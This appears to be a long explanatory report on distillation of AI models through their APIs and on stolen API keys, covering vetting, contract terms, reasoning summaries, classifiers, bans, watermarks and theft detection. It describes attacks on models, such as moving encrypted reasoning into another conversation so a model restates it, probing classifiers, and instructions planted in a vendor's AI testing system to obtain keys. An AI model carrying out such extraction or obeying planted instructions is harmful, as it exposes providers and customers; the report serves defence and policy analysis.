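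Nationality and residence also affect access. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use or offer its API outside a list of supported countries, which does not include Russia. Taken literally, its requirement for an ID from a supported country would also exclude a Russian researcher who lives in Germany and has only Russian documents. One person replying in *Organization Verification Policy* noted that the checking service recognises Russian internal passports, but that OpenAI in effect tells applicants on its help page to try and see. Such a researcher may have done nothing suspicious, while a well-funded lab can pay a proxy to get around the restriction.

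### Approval in advance

Under a trusted-access arrangement, a provider vets a customer before giving it a powerful model or permission for an unusual use. A company planning a large benchmark or an approved distillation project could register the account, purpose, expected volume and dates. The provider could then compare the traffic with the registration. If a project registered for 50,000 medical questions sent two million programming tasks, the provider would have a reason to investigate.

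Restricting access may also deter copiers. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. But copiers may prefer a slightly weaker model that anyone can buy, and an attempt by an approved customer might be harder to notice.

Researchers don't always have such a route. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They found large differences in detail and many passages that left researchers uncertain. For example, OpenAI required its own review and approval for work on national security or intelligence, but the team found no direct link for requesting it. They also warn that companies building AI systems may struggle to comply with the terms when they benchmark against OpenAI's or Anthropic's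 models.

These contracts also restrict research on extraction. OpenAI counts extraction attacks as reverse engineering, so security researchers would need its permission to test them on its models without breaching the agreement. OpenAI could therefore choose who tests its models.

Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight. Universities would no longer have to interpret five sets of changing terms, which Davidson and colleagues think would add considerably to their workload. The team inferred this burden from the documents and did not interview affected researchers, so the study doesn't measure how many projects the terms have stopped or changed. The addendum would also need a way to verify researchers, since a copier could claim to be a university laboratory.

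### Human review and appeals

A reviewer can ask a customer to explain its project, which a detector can't do. An honest customer should be able to give an explanation and support it with evaluation results, a working product or records of the model it trained, for example. Reviewing all 1,475 flags from the example at half an hour each would take about 740 hours, or more than 18 forty-hour weeks. The independent second check would reduce the flags to about 450, which would take less than six weeks to review.

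Reviews have drawbacks for both sides. The customer may have to show its plans to a company that also competes with it, and the provider can't explain exactly what triggered the flag without helping copiers avoid it next time. A reasonable compromise is to tell the customer what it is suspected of and which dates are in question, but keep the detection rule secret.

Anthropic and OpenAI can both cut off a customer's access without first proving extraction in court. Anthropic may suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking its use restrictions. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and accepts no liability for losses that the suspension causes. OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates the agreement, without warning if necessary. It promises reasonable efforts to restore access promptly once it verifies that the customer has "resolved the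 condition". An innocent customer has no violation to resolve, so it needs someone to reconsider the accusation.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) links to an appeal form. On the verification thread, a reply apparently from OpenAI staff offered manual review to users who thought their rejection was a false positive. If an appeal fails, customers must allow time for informal talks before arbitration, 45 days with Anthropic and 60 with OpenAI. A business whose product depends on the model could lose its customers in that time.

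There is little public evidence on wrongful bans for extraction. It includes an anonymous company's claim that its benchmarks led to Anthropic's accusation, and the complaints after OpenAI's wave of bans in November, which may have had other causes. A count of successful appeals would be an imperfect measure of wrongful bans, because some wrongly banned customers move to another provider without appealing, and some copiers may win their appeals.

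### Theft, breach of contract or competition

Providers and their critics disagree about what is wrong with unauthorised distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls the campaigns industrial-scale theft. It recommends that the US government restrict exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then add sanctions if they continue. The economic argument is that American labs spend billions on training and recover the money by selling access, so a lab that copies the result and gives it away undermines that business without having paid for the research.

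The legal case for theft is less settled. The same article calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets. The provider sells ordinary answers to anyone who pays, so it is hard to see how they are secret. It has a better argument that the reasoning traces it deliberately hides are trade secrets. The article suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against unauthorised access to computers, may fit more directly because the copiers used fraudulent credentials. That theory depends on how they gained access, so it would be much weaker against a customer who signed up honestly and then trained a rival model.

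Breach of contract is the simplest claim against such a customer, but it may recover little money. Anthropic's standard terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability for damages to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spent $50,000 on Claude in that period and trained a rival model on the answers would apparently owe Anthropic at most $50,000, unless a court refused to apply the limit, for example because of fraud. OpenAI's cap does not apply to wilful misconduct. Both companies can also ask a court to order the customer to stop. A lab that bought its transcripts from a proxy may have no contract with the provider.

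Defenders of distillation, including China's Ministry of Commerce, argue that it is normal competition. Companies routinely buy rivals' products to learn from them, and a copier with a genuine account has paid for every answer. Banning customers from building competing products also protects the companies that are already ahead. These are reasonable objections to the contract terms that ban this, but they don't answer the complaints about fraud.

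Critics also accuse the American labs of hypocrisy. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a notably sceptical reaction to the February disclosure. Anthropic had agreed the previous September to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries, and it faced a separate case over scraping Reddit. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for action against companies that copy them, but defend their own data collection as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

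Just Security's article answers that the Chinese labs evaded access controls with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that copyright owners can sue American labs in American courts. It also argues that the government has a national security interest in keeping these abilities from China's military, however the American labs obtained their own data. The point about fraud is strong. The security argument gives the government a reason to act against particular countries, but it doesn't show that distillation is theft, since it wouldn't apply to a French company that did the same thing.

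The charge of hypocrisy is harder to answer when there is no fraud. A customer who uses its real name and trains a model on Claude's answers has broken an agreement with Anthropic. The same article concedes that American labs may have broken the terms of the websites they scraped. A lab that considers the customer's breach wrong needs to explain why the scraping was acceptable. Fair use is only part of an answer, because it is a defence to copyright claims and doesn't by itself excuse a breach of contract.

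## What can a provider do once it suspects extraction?

A provider that suspects extraction can respond in many ways, from watching the account more closely to banning it. How severe the response should be depends on how likely the suspicion is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. If p is the probability that a flagged account is extracting, a measure does more good than harm when

p > harm to an honest customer / (harm to an honest customer + benefit against a copier)

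If banning an honest business does nine times as much harm as banning a copier does good, the provider should be at least 90% sure before it bans an account. In the earlier example with a million accounts, the detector alone was right about 32% of the accounts it flagged, and an independent second check raised this to 96%, so a ban would be justified only after the second check. Temporarily lowering an account's usage limit might do only a quarter as much harm to an honest business as it does good against a copier. The provider would then need to be only 20% sure, so the detector's flag alone would be enough.

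Some measures, such as hiding the model's reasoning, apply to all customers. The provider then doesn't have to identify who is copying the model, but the service gets worse for every honest customer.

### Watching and slowing a suspect

A provider can monitor a suspicious account more closely by keeping fuller records and having a person review them. The copying continues during the review. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, another week would have allowed 20 million more exchanges. But the provider may find more of the operator's accounts and learn what the operator is after. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the operation from data generation to launch. Honest customers under review lose some privacy, since staff may read their prompts.

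Lowering account limits mostly delays extraction. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples in a major fine-tuning stage of R1. A network that collects 100,000 answers a day needs eight days to gather that many, or sixteen if the provider halves the limits on those accounts. The delay helps if the provider uses it to find the rest of the network, because otherwise the copier ends up with the same data.

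Anthropic tightens the limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Repeated extraction attempts are a better trigger than high volume, because many honest customers also have high volume. If a provider lowers a customer's limit by mistake, the customer gets slower service or error messages, but can at least see that something is wrong and complain.

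### Blocking single requests

A provider can also refuse a suspicious request without closing the account. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI trains its models to decline attempts to obtain their hidden reasoning, using previously successful attacks as training examples. One classifier checks incoming requests, and another checks the output before it reaches the customer. The output check includes the values the model passes to outside tools, because reasoning could leak there even if the visible answer contains none.

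Anthropic runs a two-stage classifier on its main commercial models. Two-stage systems usually apply a fast check to everything and a slower, more accurate one to whatever the first flags. 许 reports a false positive rate below 0.1% and says the classifier has blocked several new techniques for getting Claude to restate its reasoning in another form.

If a provider wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests, someone who asks three questions a day would have about one blocked each year. A coding agent would be blocked more often because it sends many more requests. If a task takes 200 requests and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. In practice the mistakes probably cluster. A tutoring product that keeps asking the model to explain its working might have many requests blocked, while most other customers have none.

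Blocking works best against attempts to obtain hidden reasoning, because few honest customers make such attempts. It does little against someone copying the model by collecting ordinary solutions to programming exercises, since a student might send the same request.

### What a summary still gives away

OpenAI and Anthropic normally show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. 许 reports an Anthropic test of how much this protects against extraction. Student models trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, while those trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%.

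The full traces were therefore worth 8.6 percentage points, or 43 more solved problems. But the summaries still produced a student that scored 89% as high. To work out how much of the teacher's help they passed on, one also needs the student's score before training, b, which 许 doesn't give:

share of the improvement kept = (71.8 − b) / (80.4 − b)

The summaries passed on 72% of the improvement if the student started at 50%, 44% if it started at 65%, and 17% if it started at 70%. So the comparison shows that full traces are more useful than summaries, but not whether summaries pass on most of the improvement or only a little.

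OpenAI ran a similar experiment, which 日本時事新聞 describes in more detail. A GPT-6 Astra-class model worked through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model, one on summaries of its reasoning and the other on the full text, and tested both on cybersecurity problems before and after a little reinforcement learning.

| Test | Stage | Reasoning budget (weighted tokens) | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
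|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws, whereas the teacher's security tasks were defensive. OpenAI concludes that a model trained on full traces learns skills that carry over to other tasks, and that protecting the traces limits how much ability a copier can gain.

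However, the student trained on summaries rose from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro after the reinforcement learning. A copier with enough computing power can apparently make up for much of what the summaries leave out. The student trained on summaries also outperformed the one trained on full traces when both had few tokens for reasoning, perhaps because the one trained on full traces had learned to work at length and ran out.

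Reasoning summaries create problems for people who run AI agents. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what an agent did. O’Shei concedes that a model's written reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, sometimes before it does something destructive. In the earlier example, the customer paid 17.6 cents for a contract summary, including 12 cents for reasoning they might never see.

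Another complaint is that hiding the reasoning leaves customers with incomplete records. In the blog post *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, patrick (2026) reports finding a 600-character signature and no reasoning text in Claude Code's session logs. The post explains that Anthropic encrypts the reasoning and keeps the key, and that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full text. A company can still log what its agent received, wrote and did, which is enough to reconstruct most accidents but not always to explain why the agent acted as it did. Giving vetted customers the full traces is a sensible compromise, although a copier might try to pass the vetting or buy traces from a vetted customer.

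### Tying reasoning to its conversation

During a long task, the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue. The customer's program sends the whole conversation back with each new request, and this has to include that reasoning. Anthropic returns the reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the program can store and send back but cannot read.

This created the weakness that operators exploited in the July campaign against OpenAI. According to 日本時事新聞, they moved encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and got a model to reproduce it in readable form.

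OpenAI and Anthropic now tie the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. One way to do this is to compute a fingerprint of all the text before the reasoning and include that fingerprint in the encrypted block. When the block comes back, the server computes the fingerprint again from the earlier text. If anyone has changed that text, the fingerprints won't match and the server can refuse to use the block.

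When this check fails, Anthropic's API returns an error unless the developer has chosen to continue without the affected reasoning. Anthropic's *Release notes* say that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 enforce the check for every account. On Fable 5.1, the error is the default only for accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models drop the affected reasoning instead. Both companies also prevent older models with weaker protection from reading newer models' reasoning.

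Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API can leave out reasoning that a different account produced if that account is no longer in good standing. A proxy that moves a conversation from a banned account to a new one may therefore lose the reasoning produced under the banned account.

Honest developers also edit conversations, usually to save money. Suppose a coding agent receives a 50,000-token error log, and its developer replaces the log with a short summary once the model has read it. Keeping the log for another 40 requests would add 2 million input tokens, which cost $16 at Fable 5.2's list price before any discount for repeated text. But replacing the log makes the model lose the reasoning that followed. 日本時事新聞 reports that this can lead to more tokens, higher costs, longer waits and worse answers, because the model has to redo that reasoning.

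OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation without editing what is already there, and offers its own tool for shortening conversations while keeping the later reasoning. Developers who have built their own shortening tools must rewrite them or lose that reasoning. This is annoying, but most products need the change only once, and honest customers can see the problem and fix it.

### How far extraction fell

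OpenAI tested these defences with six attacking models that adapted their tactics to what they observed and had only the information available to an outside user. 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates.

| What the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

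OpenAI saw 16,000 requests on July 24 and 25 but hasn't said how many succeeded. At a 54.0% success rate, they would have produced 8,640 pieces of reasoning, compared with 32 at 0.2%.

This is a large improvement, but an average can hide one technique that works nearly every time, and a copier who found it would use it for every request. OpenAI therefore advises other developers to keep a record of successful attacks and try them again after each update. The test also compares two models as well as two sets of defences, so some of the drop may come from the newer model itself. OpenAI hasn't published how often the new defences block legitimate requests, which matters because a system that blocked everything would score 0% on this test.

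Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that, in real traffic, "early evidence suggests" the data that distillers harvest has fallen by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

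The narrower wording matters because a copier can still train on Claude's final answers and summaries, so a 99% drop in extracted reasoning could come with a much smaller drop in copying. The range is also wide. A campaign that used to collect 800,000 reasoning traces would now get between 8,000 and 80,000, and 80,000 might still be enough for some useful training.

Anthropic can only count the extraction it recognises. If copiers switched to a technique that its classifiers miss, measured extraction would fall even if actual extraction hadn't. The count would also fall if copiers moved to another provider. Still, undetected extraction is unlikely to explain all of a drop this large, since Anthropic closed a route that copiers were using heavily.

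### Altering answers in secret

As a more aggressive measure, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect extraction, so that the copiers gain less from them. A provider could remove useful steps from the reasoning, rewrite it so that a model trained on it learns poorly, or plant mistakes.

The difficulty is making a model's outputs less useful for training a student model without making them worse for customers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) says that the best earlier methods were impractical because they made the teacher model's own answers significantly worse. It instead uses a second language model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning traces. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the rewriting cut the student's accuracy by up to 61.3% compared with training on the original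 traces, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

This method is promising, but OpenAI and Anthropic already withhold the full traces, so they would have to apply it to summaries or answers to benefit much. Results on short maths problems also may not carry over to long programming tasks. Unlike a maths answer, a program has no single correct text that the provider can preserve while changing everything else.

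Copiers who run quality checks may also notice the tampering. Suppose a copier regularly sends 200 questions to which it knows the answers, and the model normally gets 10 wrong. If the provider spoils 5% of the correct answers, the expected number of errors rises to between 19 and 20, about three standard deviations above normal, so the copier would probably notice. If the provider spoils only 0.5%, the copier won't notice, but the student model will be hardly any worse.

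The strongest reason against secretly altering answers is that it harms honest customers. With the detector in the earlier example, two-thirds of the altered answers would go to innocent accounts if every flagged account sent the same amount of traffic. A wrongly blocked customer gets an error and can appeal, but one who gets a subtly worse answer doesn't know there is anything to appeal. The company that summarises contracts might miss a termination clause and blame the model, or pass the mistake on to a client.

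Planting mistakes in the answers sent to a flagged account can harm innocent people even when the flag is correct. When Moonshot relayed its Kimi customers' requests to Claude, any mistake planted in Claude's answers would have reached those customers.

Secretly altering answers also affects legitimate customers. Once they know that a provider sometimes does this, they can't be sure that an odd result is an ordinary error. This would be a particular problem for benchmark researchers, whose traffic is among the most likely to look like extraction. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Planting errors would degrade that experience. Shortening or rewording the reasoning would be easier to defend, provided that the final answer stays correct and the provider says publicly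 that it does this.

### Watermarks

A watermark changes answers so that the provider can later show that someone trained a model on them. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the teacher slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice this preference, but a student trained on enough of the text may pick it up.

To test a suspected student, the provider generates T tokens with it and counts how many, g, fall in the favoured half. An unrelated model should average T/2, so the provider computes

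z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens fall in the favoured half, z = 200 / 50 = 4. Chance alone would produce a result this high about once in 30,000 tests. If the student has picked up only a quarter of that preference, with 50.5% of its tokens in the favoured half, the provider needs a sample of 160,000 tokens to reach the same score. The provider can run the test without the copier's cooperation if the student is sold publicly or its weights can be downloaded.

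The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which they aren't in real text, so false alarms are more common than calculated. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* says that most API watermarks rely on such statistics and have a false-alarm rate high enough for an accused company to plausibly deny copying. The paper's own watermark makes the student respond to a chosen trigger with a chosen pattern. In its tests, about ten queries were enough to identify every watermarked student with no false alarms.

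Even a perfect watermark would show only that the teacher's text was in the training data, not how it got there. People post Claude's answers on public websites, and a lab that collects web pages may pick them up without opening an account. A rare pattern that the provider gave only to suspected accounts would be much better evidence. Watermarks don't reduce the amount of text extracted, but they could supply some of the proof missing from public accusations.

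### Charging for failed attempts

Finding a way around a classifier may take hundreds of attempts, which cost nothing if blocked requests are free. Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests on September 24, 2026, but only where the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%, 许 reports.

The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. At 5.6 cents per attempt, a success costs about 10 cents if 54% of attempts succeed and $28 if only 0.2% do. Charging and blocking therefore reinforce each other, since a higher charge per attempt adds more to the cost of a success when fewer attempts succeed.

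This works only on copiers who pay for their own usage. With a stolen key, the victim pays for the failed attempts. On a flat-rate subscription, a failed attempt may use up some of the allowance but doesn't add to the bill.

The average cost to honest API customers is tiny. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they pay for one unanswered request in every thousand. But these charges are still the provider's mistake, and customers whose work resembles extraction will pay them more often. Refunding customers who successfully appeal would correct most of these charges without making attacks free again.

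### Bans

A ban limits how long an account can collect answers:

harvest per account = requests per day × days until the ban

Banning accounts quickly forces an extractor to use more of them. An account that sends 850 requests a day, the average at Alibaba's peak, collects 25,500 answers in a month. If the provider bans the account after two hours, it collects about 71. Gathering 800,000 answers would then take more than 11,000 accounts instead of 32. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许. The typical account's lifespan would be more informative than these fastest cases.

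A ban within two hours leaves little time to ask the customer for an explanation. Banning that quickly is reasonable when an account repeatedly tries to extract protected reasoning, but much less so when the only evidence is heavy use, because a mistaken ban can shut down an honest company's product. If the copier is using a stolen key, the provider can stop the copying by revoking that key, without banning the victim's account.

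Bans also work better when new accounts are harder to get. In February Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said operators exploited most often. Honest students and small companies face the same checks.

On November 20, OpenAI widened its grounds for bans. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's revised usage policies forbid using its models or their output to create, grade or select training material for a model meant to replace its own. The rule also covers people who do this for someone else without training a model themselves, so OpenAI can act against a data vendor without showing that the vendor built a competing model.

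Bans and blocks also cost the provider money. 许 reports that Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At Fable 5.2's list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $8 million if all were input and $40 million if all were output, though much of this traffic probably went to cheaper models.

### Moving to a less protected model

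Anthropic acknowledges that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, since defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. It also warns that distillers can move to a model with weaker protection. Zhipu did something like this when it gave up on Fable.

The industry as a whole may therefore benefit less than Anthropic's figures suggest. Suppose copiers used to extract 100 million reasoning tokens a day from Anthropic, and its defences cut this by 95%, to 5 million. If the copiers now get 60 million a day from a competitor, the total has fallen by only 35%. Neither company would see this shift in its own logs, and no one has published figures showing how much extraction has moved to other providers.

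Some extractors move to another model from the same company. If a provider protects its newest model but not last year's, extraction becomes less rewarding but doesn't stop, because the older model's outputs can still be good training data. OpenAI has started to apply some of GPT-6.2's improved defences to GPT-6 Astra. Doing this for every model still on sale is harder, because each change may break products that customers built years ago, and the provider earns less from its older models every month.

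## How does a stolen key give itself away?

A thief with a stolen API key is using an honest customer's account, which may have a long payment history and high usage limits, so identity checks and bans on suspicious new accounts don't help. The best evidence of theft is usually a change in how the key is used.

### How keys leak

Developers often write a key directly into a program while testing it, then publish the program without removing the key. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, searches code uploaded to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Public uploads grew by 43% that year, so AI-service leaks per upload rose by about 27%. The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) puts the total for all kinds of secrets at 29 million.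 Some leaked keys are useless to a thief because they have expired or belong to empty accounts.

AI coding tools may be part of the reason. daily.dev's *GitGuardian reports an 81% surge of AI service leaks* gives a leak rate of 3.2% for uploads made with Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with a baseline of 1.5%. But people who use these tools may be less experienced, or may write more software that needs keys.

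Anyone can download a mobile app, unpack it and search it for keys. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who did this to 1.8 million Android apps with ten rented servers and TruffleHog, a free tool that defenders also use. The criminal's system sent working credentials to a Telegram group. Thieves search websites, chatbots and software containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run) the same way.

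Some keys were harmless when their owners published them. Google used one key format for many services, including Maps, whose keys normally sit in the code of public web pages. If someone later turned on Gemini in the same project, the old Maps key could start working for Gemini too. Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, found 2,863 live Google keys exposed online, according to The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026).

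Other thieves take keys from developers' computers. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes credential-stealing malware and poisoned packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. These packages steal the keys they find and spread by infecting the developer's own releases. Anthropic also found fake AI programs, some posing as Claude Code, that stayed on the victim's computer and sent the thief the new credential when the victim replaced a stolen one.

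A customer can also lose a key through a vendor that holds it. One Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system and obtained the vendor's production keys for several AI providers. The criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

Thieves often try leaked keys within minutes. The security company Entro deliberately published working Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Cabra reports in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that the first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes at the fastest. Entro used only a few cloud accounts, but Unit 42 has also seen attackers connect exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes. The theft led to nearly $1 million in charges before anyone discovered and contained it. Unit 42 doesn't say how long this took, but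 it estimates that a transfer station can make tens of millions of calls and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees a day, so a few days could be enough.

### Comparing a key with its own past

A provider looking for extraction often has to compare an account with other customers' accounts, because a copier may have been copying since the account opened. With a stolen key, the provider can usually compare new requests with the customer's own requests from before the theft. The contract-summary company, for example, has only ever sent contracts, so more contracts are no cause for suspicion.

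The provider can also ask the key's owner. A suspected copier has a reason to lie, but the owner of a stolen key wants to stop the thief and can often check whether its own software sent the requests. The provider therefore needs much less evidence to alert the owner than to impose a ban.

The comparison works best when made separately for each key. In *Urgent*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that charges had jumped from a baseline of $3 to nearly $5,000 within 48 hours. The customer's other keys had made fewer than 700 requests combined. A large company's total spending can hide such a jump. If one key's spending rises from $3 a day to $300, the total bill of a company that spends $10,000 a day rises by only about 3%.

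A new key has no past use to compare with. Unit 42 says that thieves who take over a developer's account can create keys, remove billing limits, and turn off alerts and logging. The owner should therefore get a notice of any such change through a channel that can't be switched off from the developer's account.

### The signs

Suppose the contract company runs one server in Frankfurt, has customers who work German office hours, and always calls the same model from a Python program. Each sign of theft also has an innocent explanation.

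| Sign | What theft might look like | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New country or network | Requests from a hosting company in Vietnam | A move to another cloud company |
| Unfamiliar client software | A program written in Go | The company rewrote its own program |
| New model or region | Image generation, or a data centre in the United States | A trial of a new feature |
| Test calls, then sustained load | A request for the list of models, then 50 prompts a minute for hours | A developer tests and launches a product |
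| Unusual hours | Most requests arrive between midnight and 6 a.m. | An overnight job |
| Distant origins at once | Frankfurt and São Paulo within the same minute | A backup server abroad |
| Jump in spending | A month's usual bill by lunchtime | A large new customer, or a bug that repeats requests |

A request's location is more useful for spotting a stolen server key than a stolen personal account, because servers stay in one place. But if a proxy service uses the stolen key, its customers' requests all arrive from the proxy's machines, so a single origin doesn't rule out theft.

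Unit 42's list of evidence from recent thefts includes the client name "Go-http-client/2.0", which programs written in Go send by default. Many legitimate programs send it too, but it is suspicious on a key that only a Python program has used before. This is particularly so because new-api, which Unit 42 found behind several transfer stations, is written in Go.

Test calls can reveal a thief before they run up a large bill. In Entro's experiment, one thief first checked the account's AWS spending. Another checked the list of available models nine times. The thieves then tried hundreds of times to run models, but every attempt failed because Entro had limited the keys' permissions.

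A spending alert would miss these first calls because they cost almost nothing, but the owner can watch for requests that its software never makes. Under a statistical rule of thumb, an event that hasn't happened in n days probably has a true rate below 3/n per day (with 95% confidence). If the contract tool hasn't asked for a list of models in 90 days, an alert on the first such request should give at most about one false alarm a month. One company can tolerate that, but a provider with a million keys could get 33,000 false alarms a day at the same rate, so it would have to send automatic notices or wait for a second sign of theft.

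When a customer moves to another cloud provider, its network, region and client software may all change at once, so those three signs together may be only weak evidence of theft. An innocent explanation is much less likely when a new network is followed within an hour by test calls, use of an unfamiliar model and a hundredfold rise in spending.

### How soon an alert arrives

In February 2026, a three-person software company in Mexico was billed $82,314.44 for 48 hours of Gemini use after its API key was stolen. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* takes the figures from one developer's Reddit post, which says the company usually spent $180 a month. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, dates the theft to February 11 and 12 and says the thief mainly used Gemini 3 Pro's image and text models. Two ordinary days would have cost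 about $12, so the bill was nearly 6,900 times the normal amount.

An alert for this company could work as follows:

1. **Baseline.** $180 a month is about $0.25 an hour. Suppose that the busiest hour of the past 90 days cost $2.
2. **Threshold.** The company sets the alert at ten times its busiest hour, or $20 in any hour.
3. **Crossing.** If the thief spends evenly, the rate is $82,314 / 48 = $1,715 an hour, which passes $20 after 42 seconds.

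The company doesn't get the alert after 42 seconds, though, because the usage data first has to arrive and a program has to check it:

charges at the alert = hourly rate × (time to reach the threshold + delay in the data + wait for the next check)

| Data used | Delay in the data | Time between checks | Latest alert | Charges by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request logs | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | About 11 minutes | About $300 |
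| Hourly usage report | 1 hour | 1 hour | About 2 hours | About $3,450 |
| Slow billing data | 10 hours | 1 hour | About 11 hours | About $18,900 |

Getting billing data sooner would save thousands of dollars here, while a better threshold would save at most a few. The ten-hour delay comes from *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a complaint by someone whose family runs a tyre shop in Brazil. The person says billing data took that long to appear after an old Maps key ran up $14,000 in Gemini charges.

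Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes a similar delay. Jesse Davies, an Australian consultant, had set a budget of A$10. By the time the alert arrived the next morning, Google had charged him A$10,000. It charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to customer support. Google had also automatically raised the account's spending limit during the attack.

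Davies's attacker found a public web service that Davies had published months earlier and used his key through it without ever copying the key, because Google's proxy added it to every request. Checking for a new network or client might have found nothing, since the requests reached Gemini through Davies's own service. But the volume of more than 60,000 requests was still abnormal.

A patient thief can stay below an hourly threshold. If the thief in the Mexican example spent $10 an hour, they would never trigger the $20 alert but would cost the company $7,200 a month. A second threshold of $60 a day, ten times the usual daily spending, would catch the theft within six hours.

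### Thieves who blend in

Some thieves spread their usage over many keys so that no owner sees a large change. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. Anthropic says the hacktivist's software searched public containers for keys, checked that they worked, and rotated between them to blend in with the owners' traffic. If a thief spreads $1,000 a day over 100 keys, each owner pays $10 more a day. An owner who normally spends $500 a day would see a 2% rise, well within ordinary variation.

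The key's owner can still detect extra requests by comparing its own count with the provider's. If the owner's server recorded 41,000 requests in a day and the provider billed for 41,900, something else sent the other 900. This works however well the thief imitates the owner, as long as all honest requests pass through one logged system. Retries can cause small differences, but the owner can resolve them by comparing request IDs if the provider lists them. This check would also have missed Davies's case if the count came from the service the attacker was using.

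Vendors make counting harder because they may send requests from their own systems on the customer's behalf. In a case from Anthropic's September report, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks after getting it from the victim's software vendors. The criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, used it to break into a French retail chain and probe an online identity service. Anthropic doesn't say what eventually exposed the theft. A customer in that position could easily mistake the extra usage for the vendors' work.

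### Secret scanning

Secret scanning is meant to find a leaked key before a thief uses it. It works best when keys have a recognisable format, such as the "sk-ant-" at the start of Anthropic's keys. If each character could be any of 64 symbols, a random string would have about a 1 in 4.4 trillion chance of beginning with those seven characters, so a string of the right length that does is fairly certain to be a key or an imitation of one.

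GitHub runs a partner programme for this:

1. A provider gives GitHub the pattern that its keys follow.
2. GitHub searches public code for the pattern.
3. When it finds a match, it sends the provider the key and the place where it appeared.
4. The provider checks whether the key is real and still works, then revokes it or warns the owner.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all take part, but they respond to leaked keys differently. Anthropic automatically deactivates keys that GitHub reports, and OpenAI says it may disable any key it finds in public. Google blocks Gemini keys it knows have leaked. Amazon restricts what a leaked AWS key can do, which may leave part of the customer's system working. Automatic revocation can break an honest customer's product without warning, but waiting for the customer to read an email gives a thief plenty of time to use the key.

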